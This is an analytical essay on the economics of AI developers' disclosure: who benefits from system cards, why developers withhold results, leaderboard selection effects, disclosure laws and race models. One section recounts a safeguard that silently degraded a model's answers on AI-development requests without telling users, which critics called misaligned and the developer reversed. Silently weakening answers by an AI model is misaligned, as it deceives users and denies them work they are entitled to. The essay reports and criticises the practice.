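Unravelling requires customers who reward a good result. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, Fishman and Hagerty (2003) dropped the assumption that every customer can understand what a seller discloses. They found that if too small a share of customers can understand it, the seller may not disclose voluntarily. A law requiring disclosure then benefits informed customers, leaves uninformed customers no better or worse off, and harms the seller.

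The example of ten developers with scores from 1 to 10 roughly illustrates how all developers can choose not to publish, in a simpler setting than Fishman and Hagerty's. Suppose that a developer loses the equivalent of one point by publishing its score, because rivals learn from it. If all customers understand scores, the developer with a 10 gains 4.5 points by publishing, since customers no longer value its model at the average of 5.5. This gain is much larger than the one-point loss. If only a fifth of customers understand scores and the rest still value the model at 5.5, the average gain across all customers is 0.9 points, so the developer doesn't publish. The other nine don't publish either, because they have even less to gain.

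If this view is right, a law requiring system cards would mostly help people who can already read them. It would widen the knowledge gap between evaluators and general readers by any measure, because only the evaluators would learn from the cards. This is a reason to doubt that the law alone would inform the public, though not a reason to oppose it, since only the seller would be worse off.

Fishman and Hagerty's result that uninformed customers gain nothing is probably too pessimistic for AI. According to Di Maggio and Pagano, some customers in their model can see whether a seller has disclosed something but understand none of it. Most people who open a system card understand some of it, and many more hear about it from someone who understands it better.

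Di Maggio and Pagano also find that regulators have more reason to require disclosure when it is hard to understand, because unskilled buyers then put less effort into studying it and a mandate wastes less of their time. They suggest that when disclosure is hard enough to study, a regulator might do better to let only skilled buyers into the market.

### The cost of reading system cards

Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, divide using a disclosure into three steps. An investor has to learn that the disclosure exists, get the report and find the relevant item in it, and then work out what the item means for the company's value. They call the costs of these steps awareness, acquisition and integration costs. Because of these costs, investors choose whether to learn from a published document,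 much as they choose whether to pay for private research.

System cards are free to download, but finding information in them takes time. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, alongside release pages and evaluation reports. The documents they class as system cards average about 30,700 words. The collection must also include much shorter documents, because 22 of that length would total about 675,000 words. Anthropic's reports are the longest on average.

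At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read and the whole collection takes about 32 hours. Technical writing probably takes longer, and a reader who finishes still has to compare cards that differ in their tests and settings. Campsie and colleagues also found that some cards are mostly about capabilities and others mostly about safety.

Skilled readers also run short of time. Blankespoor and colleagues found that even professional investors have to ration their attention on days when many companies report earnings. Readers of AI results faced a similar problem in early September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within a week. An evaluator with a large team can divide up the documents, but a journalist working alone will probably have to pick one.

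### The hidden limit on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its launch post listed three subjects on which safeguards would pass a request to the weaker Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). In the post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out, the post left out a fourth subject, which Anthropic described only in Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card.

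That subject was the development of leading language models, such as designing chips for AI or building the systems that train a model. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal workings. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

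Expert readers found the paragraph almost at once. Someone posted Anthropic's card on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and 52 minutes later a commenter quoted most of the paragraph. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, explained it the same day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, writing that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned AI". The next day the programmer and blogger Simon Willison shared a post about the paragraph by Jonathon Ready. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind.

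By the afternoon of June 10, a business magazine had reported the criticism and Anthropic's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible by passing these requests to Opus 4.8 too, and that developers who connect their own software to the model would get a reason for each flagged request. On June 11, Anthropic replaced the paragraph in the card and recorded the change in a list of revisions.

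For part of a day, people who had read Section 1.5 knew something important about Fable 5 that people who had read only the launch post did not. The card's executive summary mentions the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not this one. Most of the gap closed when journalists and bloggers spread the news. This fits Kim and Verrecchia's account, in which skilled readers have the greatest advantage just after publication.

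This discovery was an easy one, though. The paragraph is about 14 pages in, is written in plain English, and angered the sort of people who read system cards. A misleading benchmark setting on page 254 would take a more patient reader to find and would cause less outrage. Problems that nobody finds don't make the news, so the speed of this discovery is weak evidence about what readers miss.

The card told readers that the safeguard existed, but even skilled readers could not tell from it whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking friends who do safety research whether their work would trigger it, and practically none of them could tell. A commenter on that post later saw a notice that their request had been passed to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and said the work was good enough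 that they would not have noticed the switch otherwise. An outside evaluator testing Fable 5 on AI research might likewise have measured the weakened model without knowing it.

That post also gives a reason for keeping the safeguard silent. People trying to defeat a safeguard often send many versions of a request to see which get through, and a visible notice shows them which ones failed. But the notice also shows honest users when the safeguard has misfired, and their complaints help the developer correct it. Once Anthropic made the switch visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the system.

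### People who read for others

General readers don't need to read a system card if somebody reliable reads it for them. Blankespoor and colleagues classify the work of such intermediaries in financial markets by the costs it reduces. Data providers and journalists reduce awareness and acquisition costs by watching for disclosures, selecting from them and passing them on, and they reduce integration costs by explaining them. There is compelling evidence that data providers and journalists help investors in this way, but research on social media is still at an early stage. This weakens the analogy, because much of the news about Fable 5's hidden limit spread through social media, forums and blogs.

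A good explanation could change the baseline numbers a lot. Suppose it lowers the general reader's noise variance from 400 to 100. The reader's remaining uncertainty then falls from 80 to 50, the difference between that and the evaluator's uncertainty falls to 38.9, and the ratio to 4.5. Both the difference and the ratio are lower than before publication, so the gap has narrowed on either measure. Reading the explanation is still much less informative than reading the result with an evaluator's skill.

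Intermediaries pass on only part of what they read, and they can change it in the retelling. The original paragraph named a narrow target and said that most coding work would be unaffected. Goldman quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggesting that Fable would become "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to work on Alzheimer's disease. Goldman also quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who wrote that Anthropic had said it would sabotage others. Researchers had good reason to doubt that the safeguard would stay within its stated limits, because earlier ones had often misfired. Still, someone who saw only those posts would probably have thought the policy was much broader than Anthropic had described. Many of the best-qualified readers also have a stake in the subject. Lambert, for example, builds open models, and the policy made it harder to use Fable 5 for that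 work.

Some intermediaries write at great length. Campsie and colleagues praise Mowshowitz's often book-length analyses of individual system cards, and see the need for them as a sign of how hard the cards have become to follow. A reader who can't spare two hours for a card may not have time for a long commentary on it either.

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, by Campsie and colleagues, condenses the documents for each of 28 models into something the size of a Pokémon card. It reduces about 28,000 words on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a few scores and short descriptions. Astra's card lists a capability rating of 99, with a note that the model still leaves a lot of work unfinished in tests of business processes. A general reader can understand the card within a minute. But differences in harness, effort and safeguards, which determined the results of several of the comparisons between Fable 5 and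 GPT-5.5, are hard to fit on a card that small.

### Summaries written by AI

Anyone can now give a system card to an AI model and ask for a summary, which makes the document much quicker to search. This should lower acquisition costs, and having the model explain technical terms should lower some integration costs. *Real Effects of Information Processing Costs*, by Hwang, Kim and Laux, gives the usual argument for making disclosures easier to process, which is that investors ignore a disclosure when the work of using it outweighs what they expect to gain. The paper cites the US financial regulator's EDGAR system, introduced in 1994, as an attempt to solve that problem.

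General readers might benefit more than evaluators, because a general reader who misunderstands much of a published result has room to improve, while an evaluator who already understands it perfectly can't get more out of it by reading faster. But evaluators could use the time they save to work out the errors in the result, as in the example of the harness that adds three points, and would then gain more than general readers again.

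A summary also depends on what the reader asks for. If a user had asked for the main points of the Fable 5 card on the day of release, a summary that followed the executive summary would have left out the hidden limit. If the user had asked whether Anthropic ever weakened answers without saying so, a competent model would have found Section 1.5 in seconds, but it takes some expertise to think of that question. *Information processing costs* (Blankespoor and deHaan, 2025) describes the last step of processing as interpreting information for a specific decision, and a hospital and a legislator need different things from the same card. It is also awkward for a reader to depend on Claude for a summary of a document that Anthropic wrote about Claude.

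Developers may publish more when their reports take less effort to read. Blankespoor (2019) found in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* that American companies put more figures in their footnotes after a rule required them to file accounts in a format that computers can read. If AI developers do the same, system cards will contain more evidence for evaluators, and general readers will rely even more on software or journalists to pick out the important parts.

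## The view that developers keep their lead by choosing what to publish

Developers decide which results to include in their system cards. On this view, a developer can publish a great deal and still know much more about its models than anyone else does, because it also knows the results it left out. Economists have found several reasons for a company to stay silent even when readers suspect that a missing result is a bad one, and most of these reasons plausibly apply to AI developers. The developer's lead may therefore last, contrary to the unravelling argument, in which such suspicion pushes companies to disclose.

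### Disclosure thresholds

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing to the unravelling model. Suppose developers' test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, customers pay in proportion to the score they expect, and publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 20 points, perhaps because rivals learn from it. A developer that scores 90 publishes and is left with 70, but one that scores 30 would be left with only 10, so it stays silent.

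The dividing line, or disclosure threshold, is 40. If every developer below 40 stays silent, customers value a silent developer's model at the average, 20, and a developer whose model is worth exactly 40 gets 20 whether it publishes or not. Customers value silent developers' models correctly on average, but unlike the developers, they can't tell a model worth 5 from one worth 35.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that staying silent can be profitable even when publishing is free, as long as outsiders can't tell whether a result exists. Suppose that one developer in five has no score and can't prove it. Developers with bad scores can then hide among those with none. In this case, developers who score below 31 stay silent, and customers will pay 31 for a silent developer's model. Developers that really have no score lose out, because customers would otherwise value their models at 50.

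If q is the share of developers without a result, the threshold is 100√q / (1 + √q). Even when only one developer in a hundred has no result, those with the worst 9% of scores can still stay silent.

| | Lowest score published | Value of a silent developer's model | Gap between developers and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 20 points | 40 | 20 | 53 |
| One developer in five has no result | 31 | 31 | 152 |
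| Both | 54 | 34 | 178 |

The last column shows the information gap, averaged over all developers. With no disclosure, the gap would be 833, or 667 if one developer in five doesn't know its own score either. So voluntary publication closes most of the gap even with both obstacles, and the rest concerns models whose developers don't publish. Verrecchia also points out that the cost of disclosure may fall over time, in which case a company will publish late rather than never. For example, a developer might describe a training method once its rivals have found something better.

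Bertomeu and colleagues showed that both obstacles are special cases of a single model, in which each company has its own cost of publishing that outsiders can't see. The model reduces to Verrecchia's if the cost is the same for every company. It reduces to Dye's if each company's cost is either zero or infinite, because an infinite cost has the same effect as having no result to publish.

The cases in between are probably more realistic. Suppose developers still lose 20 points on average by publishing, but half lose nothing and the other half lose 40. Customers then assume that a silent developer would score about 28 on average. Developers who lose nothing publish any score above 28, while the others publish only above 68. A developer with a score of 30 may publish while one with a 65 stays silent, and only 52% of developers publish, compared with 60% when they all lost 20 points. Bertomeu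 and colleagues fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts, many of which contained bad news. Differences in how much managers lose by publishing can explain why they would publish bad news, which a single fixed loss can't.

Companies with good products may prefer not to publish their results, even when publishing is free and every company has a result. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) models two firms whose products differ in style as well as quality. Once customers learn that a product is as good as its rival's, some of them care less about style and choose by price, so both firms can end up earning less. Hotz and Xiao also note that American used-car dealers, restaurants and hospitals have all fought rules that would make them disclose quality. They would have had little reason to fight those rules if customers already took silence as a sign of a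 bad product. The price-competition argument doesn't fit AI benchmarks very well, because developers eagerly advertise their headline scores. It may fit less flattering measures better, such as how often a model fails at routine office work.

### One result, two audiences

In these models, every reader prefers a higher score, but a high score for hacking or virology can attract buyers and give regulators a reason to restrict the AI system.

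Suppose the developers with scores from 0 to 100 in the earlier example all have a result and can publish it for free. Regulators restrict any model with a published score above 80, which is as bad for its developer as losing 60 points, but they can't act against a developer that publishes nothing. Developers with scores from 43 to 80 will publish, while weaker ones stay silent to avoid disappointing customers and stronger ones to avoid the regulator. Customers value a silent developer's model at 43, and almost a third of the silent developers have scores above 80.

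In this example, when a developer stays silent, readers estimate its score less accurately than if no developer could publish. Their estimate is typically off by 34 points rather than 29, because the silent developers are those with the highest and lowest scores. Regulators could change this, if they had the legal power, by applying the same restrictions to any developer that stays silent. Staying silent would then no longer protect developers, and unravelling would start again.

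A second audience can also make developers more honest. Verrecchia's survey covers models in which a company makes claims that nobody can check. If the company wants to exaggerate to one audience, it has to consider how the other will react, so its claims can be more credible than if it were talking to either alone. In the single-period versions of these models, readers still don't learn everything the company knows.

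Developers can publish the results that interest buyers and leave out the ones that interest regulators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that 12 of 13 companies had published tests of their main model's capabilities, but only four had tested its risks before release and published the results at release. Their explanation is that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could lead to lawsuits. That is plausible, but some of the other nine companies may have had no risk results to publish. As in the situation Dye described, outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld results or had none.

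### What the Transparency Index shows

Each year, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities compile the index by scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could contest their scores. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

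The average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, down only five or six points from 2024, judging by their individual changes.

The indicators also changed. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine were unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously score a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Stricter indicators could easily account for a fall of five or six points, so the averages alone don't show that companies became more secretive.

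The details are more convincing. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than before, and the largest drops were Mistral's 37 points and Meta's 29. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

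The differences between companies are much larger than the change over time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing and other resources, and Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely a company's choice. But IBM had less to lose from disclosure. It put the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, which is little by the standards of leading developers, and Wan and colleagues note that the companies thought to use the most computing disclose the least about it. Verrecchia's model would predict this if a leading AI system's secrets are more valuable to rivals than those of other systems.

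Customers also seem to matter. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a model into its own products takes on some of the risk, so it has a reason to ask what is in the model.

### How developers report tests for chemical and biological risks

The index mostly records whether a company disclosed something. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They compared the tests in the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist called STREAM. The checklist covers, for example, how many questions a test had and how human experts did on it. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies had a chance to object.

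Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least partly by at least one card, and eight were met fully. No single test came close to meeting 16. The best-documented test in the o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met five of 19. No card met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, giving full details of elicitation, and specifying what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model.

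Some omissions hid important facts. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. One comparison is inexact because the experts took a harder version of the test.

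In the o3 card, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. On a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's makers recommended the harder version only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI can't have been avoiding their recommendation.

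One of STREAM's creators also took part in the comparison. The standard is newer than the three cards, so their failure to meet it is weak evidence that developers were hiding anything. The differences among the cards are stronger evidence, since each included useful details that the others left out. At least some of the omissions therefore can't have been necessary.

### Answers to a government questionnaire

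Developers might disclose more if customers asked them specific questions. Hundreds of American state and local bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which has a 23-question form for companies that want to sell them AI systems. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Officials wanted the form to help them check a product before buying it. Vendors often treated it as marketing or a low-risk formality, and many of their answers lacked the design and testing details an official would need. Their reasons included legal risk, competition and uncertainty about how readers would interpret an answer. They also had little incentive to do better, since the coalition mostly checks forms for completeness rather than accuracy.

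Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting a conversation in which officials could ask for more. The vendors in the study were small, with at most 200 employees, and many had probably built their products on someone else's model. They may have known less and had less to hide than OpenAI or Google. But companies generally have to fill in the form to sell to the coalition's members, so the study shows how little people can learn from compulsory questions when the company decides what counts as an answer.

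### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also mislead with an accurate result, by running many tests and publishing the best. The clearest example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, and developers often advertise a high ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Developers didn't have to make these versions public or reveal their scores, and the researchers never saw the scores either.

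To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A developer that published only the higher score in each pair would have gained 17 or 38 points without improving the model.

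LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but a developer who picks the best of many scores is exploiting luck. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. By a rough calculation that assumes independent errors, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

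LMArena also replied, in a statement that Willison quotes, that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. That would remove the luck of the selection from the published score if the score counted only votes cast after the developer had chosen, but the developer would still benefit from knowing which version voters preferred. LMArena added that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, although Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

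Most of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and felt that the site had treated Cohere's models unfairly. Their count of private versions is still informative, because readers had no way of knowing how many there were. Readers could subtract about 20 points for luck if they knew that a score was the best of 27, but they had no reason to do so if they didn't know that the other 26 versions existed.

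Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to let each developer test no more than about three versions at once. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (updated September 2025) limits the public ranking to generally available models and commits the site to keeping a log of changes in method.

### Developers' reasons for withholding

Developers openly acknowledge withholding information and explain why. For 27 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google withheld information on 30 and gave a more specific reason. It argued that figures for computing and model size might be harmless separately, but that someone could combine them with a description of the model and its data to work out how Google had built it.

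Developers also commonly cite security as a reason to withhold information. Google worries that people who know where its training data comes from could plant harmful material there. That concern is a reasonable argument for withholding a list of sources, but it is harder to apply to everything a developer leaves out. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at that level of detail reduces security little, if at all.

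Developers also need to keep their test questions out of later models' training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to plan something difficult or just recall facts.

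None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The need to keep test questions secret doesn't explain this, because a percentage wouldn't reveal any of them. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is withholding a result for a good reason or hiding a bad one. STREAM partly solves this problem by still giving a developer credit when it withholds details it considers too sensitive, as long as an independent party confirms having seen them.

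### Can the law compel disclosure?

If developers can't be trusted to choose what to publish, legislators could require them to publish certain information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on each new leading model and a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

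The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. They can meet many of their other duties by signing a code of practice, under which they give most of the documentation to the EU's AI Office. The code only encourages them to consider publishing this documentation. Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act requires little public disclosure.

| | Goes to the public | Goes to officials |
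|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new leading model | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from models in internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training data | Technical documentation; safety reports on the most capable models |

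Several of the most informative items are in the right-hand column. California's officials, for example, will learn something about unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. This narrows the knowledge gap between developers and officials but widens the one between officials and general readers. Confidential reporting also makes sense if publishing harms developers mainly by informing their rivals, since a confidential report does them much less harm.

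Laws of this kind are probably better at ensuring that a document exists than at controlling what is in it. Once every large developer has to publish a report with each new model, a missing report means that the developer has broken the law. But a safety framework describes what a company plans to do, not how its model performed. Under SB 53, developers choose which tests to describe and can black out trade secrets. The answers to the GovAI Coalition's questionnaire suggest how a reluctant company might use that freedom.

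Some evidence suggests that mandates work when they are specific. Hotz and Xiao cite a study of American salad dressings, in which the fattiest brands lost a lot of sales after nutrition labels became compulsory. Customers evidently hadn't worked out from the missing labels which dressings were fatty. But fat content is a single number that everyone measures the same way, and few facts about an AI model are like that.

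The evidence on AI law is weaker. Companies that had signed the EU code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11 points higher on the 2025 Transparency Index than those that hadn't. But Wan and colleagues were already scoring companies when the code came out, and they don't believe it affected the results. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The researchers expect the compulsory summaries of training data to raise future scores, though one of them helped write the code.

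### Testing less to have less to publish

A duty to publish could also lead companies to test less. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that don't know how risky their products are but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests its product can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Compulsory disclosure removes the option to withhold, which makes testing less attractive, so fewer companies do it.

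Suppose that a test is equally likely to show that a product is safe or risky. The company earns 100 if customers know the product is safe, 30 if they know it is risky, and 60 if they know that nobody has tested it. If companies must publish their results, a company that tests earns an average of 65, or 5 more than it would without testing. If the cost of a test is spread evenly across companies from 0 to 50, only a tenth of them will find testing worthwhile.

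Without the duty, customers can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result, and in this example a silent company earns about 50. A company that tests earns 100 half the time and 50 otherwise, an average of 75. That is 25 more than it would earn without testing, so half the companies test.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that test | 50% | 10% |
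| Companies that publish a good result | 25% | 5% |
| Companies that publish a bad result | 0% | 5% |
| Companies that hide a bad result | 25% | 0% |

Customers get more results under the voluntary rule, but no bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, depending on the numbers. The choice of rule makes no difference if companies are strictly liable, meaning they must compensate customers for any harm even if the companies were careful. Customers then have no reason to care about the risk, so a company neither gains nor loses by revealing it.

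This argument applies to some AI tests more than others. A developer can hardly stop measuring how well its model writes software, because it needs the results to improve the model. It could more easily skip a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Most victims of such a weapon would not be the developer's customers, though, so a bad result might hurt sales less than in Polinsky and Shavell's model and have more effect on what regulators do next. Legislators could require developers to run particular tests as well as publish the results. A developer that would rather not find anything could still comply by testing with simple prompts and little computation, which is one reason the details of elicitation matter so much.

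## The view that rival developers gain most

On this view, rival developers gain the most from a published result because they have the expertise to interpret it, the computers to act on it and a commercial reason to do so. They don't need to know how the result was achieved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is considering a project that would cost $100 million and bring in $200 million if it worked. The rival gives it a 30% chance of working, so the expected return is $60 million and it doesn't go ahead. Then another developer publishes a high score on the same kind of task without explaining its method. The rival now puts the chance at 80% and the expected return at $160 million, so it funds the project.

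That score may have reduced a general reader's uncertainty more than the rival's, because the rival knew more to begin with. The argument that rivals gain most is about who can use the knowledge, since even a much better informed legislator can't train a model.

### Results, methods and access

| What a developer releases | What a rival learns | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Results | That something is possible, and roughly how far behind it is | How to do it |
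| Methods | How the developer did it | How to make it work with its own data and computers |
| Access to the model | How the model does on the rival's own tests, plus answers it can use for training | How the developer built it |

Methods are probably the most valuable of these, and Anthropic redacted METR's report mainly to protect them. But rivals can also learn about methods from a single figure. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and some far fewer. He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A rival that has used more computation to train a weaker model has good reason to work on its algorithms before it buys more chips.

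Legislators also learned from that figure that a law covering only models above 10²⁶ operations would miss some very capable ones. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would reduce the company's competitive advantage, but thought the issue was too important to keep secret.

Publishing a result can also discourage rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites earlier models in which companies reveal progress to show their strength and commitment, or to drive out competitors who dislike risk. In the paper's own model, companies don't know how hard the problem is and can choose whether to disclose an intermediate success. A rival may benefit from the disclosure only if the success comes soon after the race begins.

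### A model of a dangerous race

A rival may respond to news by racing harder or by easing off, and the difference matters most when haste is dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to companies when they discuss AI laboratories in a summary of their work.

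Each player has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety is the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that player wins and uses it. But safety slows the player down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The probability that player i beats player j is

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

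The decisiveness of the race is m. If m is 0, luck alone decides the winner, and if m is very large, the better performer almost always wins. A player gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Enmity, η, measures how much a player minds losing.

Under these payoffs, if η is 0.9 and two equally capable players know they are equal, each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη) or 1, whichever is lower.

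| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety chosen by equal players | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |

If m is 6 and one player's capability is higher by 1, and both know it, the leader can choose full safety and still win about 85% of the time. The other player cuts corners on safety, but it wins so rarely that the chance of disaster is only about 10%. So public information makes a decisive race between equals dangerous and an unequal race much safer.

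When capabilities are private, players can respond only to their own capability. A weak player assumes that its rival is probably stronger and cuts corners, even if the rival is just as weak or too far ahead to catch. In a moderately decisive race, these weak players are the main danger because they sometimes win by luck. Equal players who know they are equal are much more careful in such a race, since cutting corners no longer gains them much. As the race becomes more decisive, they have more reason to cut corners, and public information eventually becomes more dangerous than private information. With η at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this happens at a decisiveness of 6.

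In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety with public information is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With private information, each player's safety is x/(1 + η), with the same maximum. If μ is 3 and η is 0.9, the average chance of disaster is 27% with public information and 13% with private information.

A decisiveness of 6 is high, because a player that gave up all safety would beat an otherwise equal, fully safe rival 99.8% of the time. It is hard to believe that any AI company could win that reliably by giving up safety today, when several sell similar models to many customers. The race could become more decisive if the first company to automate its research gained a large lead over the rest.

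The model's safest condition is the one where players don't know even their own capability, because then nobody can tell whether cutting corners would help. Taken literally, this would be an argument against developers testing their own AI systems. But the model leaves out Christiano's main reason for wanting better information, which is that developers who understand a danger take precautions against it.

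The race model also leaves out the possibility that publishing results leaks methods. In the model, a player who learns about a rival's capability changes its plans but doesn't become more capable. If publication also helps the weaker player catch up, it could make a safe, unequal race close and dangerous.

The paper's historical cases show that it matters whether a claim can be verified. In the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close competitor, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases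 to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that players who are behind take more risks.

### The dispute over acceleration

Oliver Habryka, commenting on Christiano's 2023 post, agreed that sharing information was probably good overall but rejected Christiano's claim that faster progress on agents with readable steps might do little harm. Habryka expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and thought the resulting agents would be among the hardest to audit. Christiano replied that such training would probably make at most a marginal difference to performance.

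Another commenter thought the harm depends mainly on what people would have built anyway. An evaluator does little harm by testing an agent much like one that hobbyists are about to build, but may do a lot by building a better agent than anyone else would have tried.

That September, Ajeya Cotra, then a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, asked 47 relatively senior people working full-time on existential risk from AI about a plan to fund better measurements of what language models could do. Cotra expected the work to bring powerful AI sooner, for example by revealing commercial uses that would attract investment, but thought that the benefits outweighed this. Thirty people replied. Asked whether the plan would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else the money could do, they answered:

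| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive or lean positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea, 11 were torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no instinct. One of those who answered "no idea" feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding once a danger was found. Another respondent supported small experiments but opposed spending $5 million to train a model on a wide range of games.

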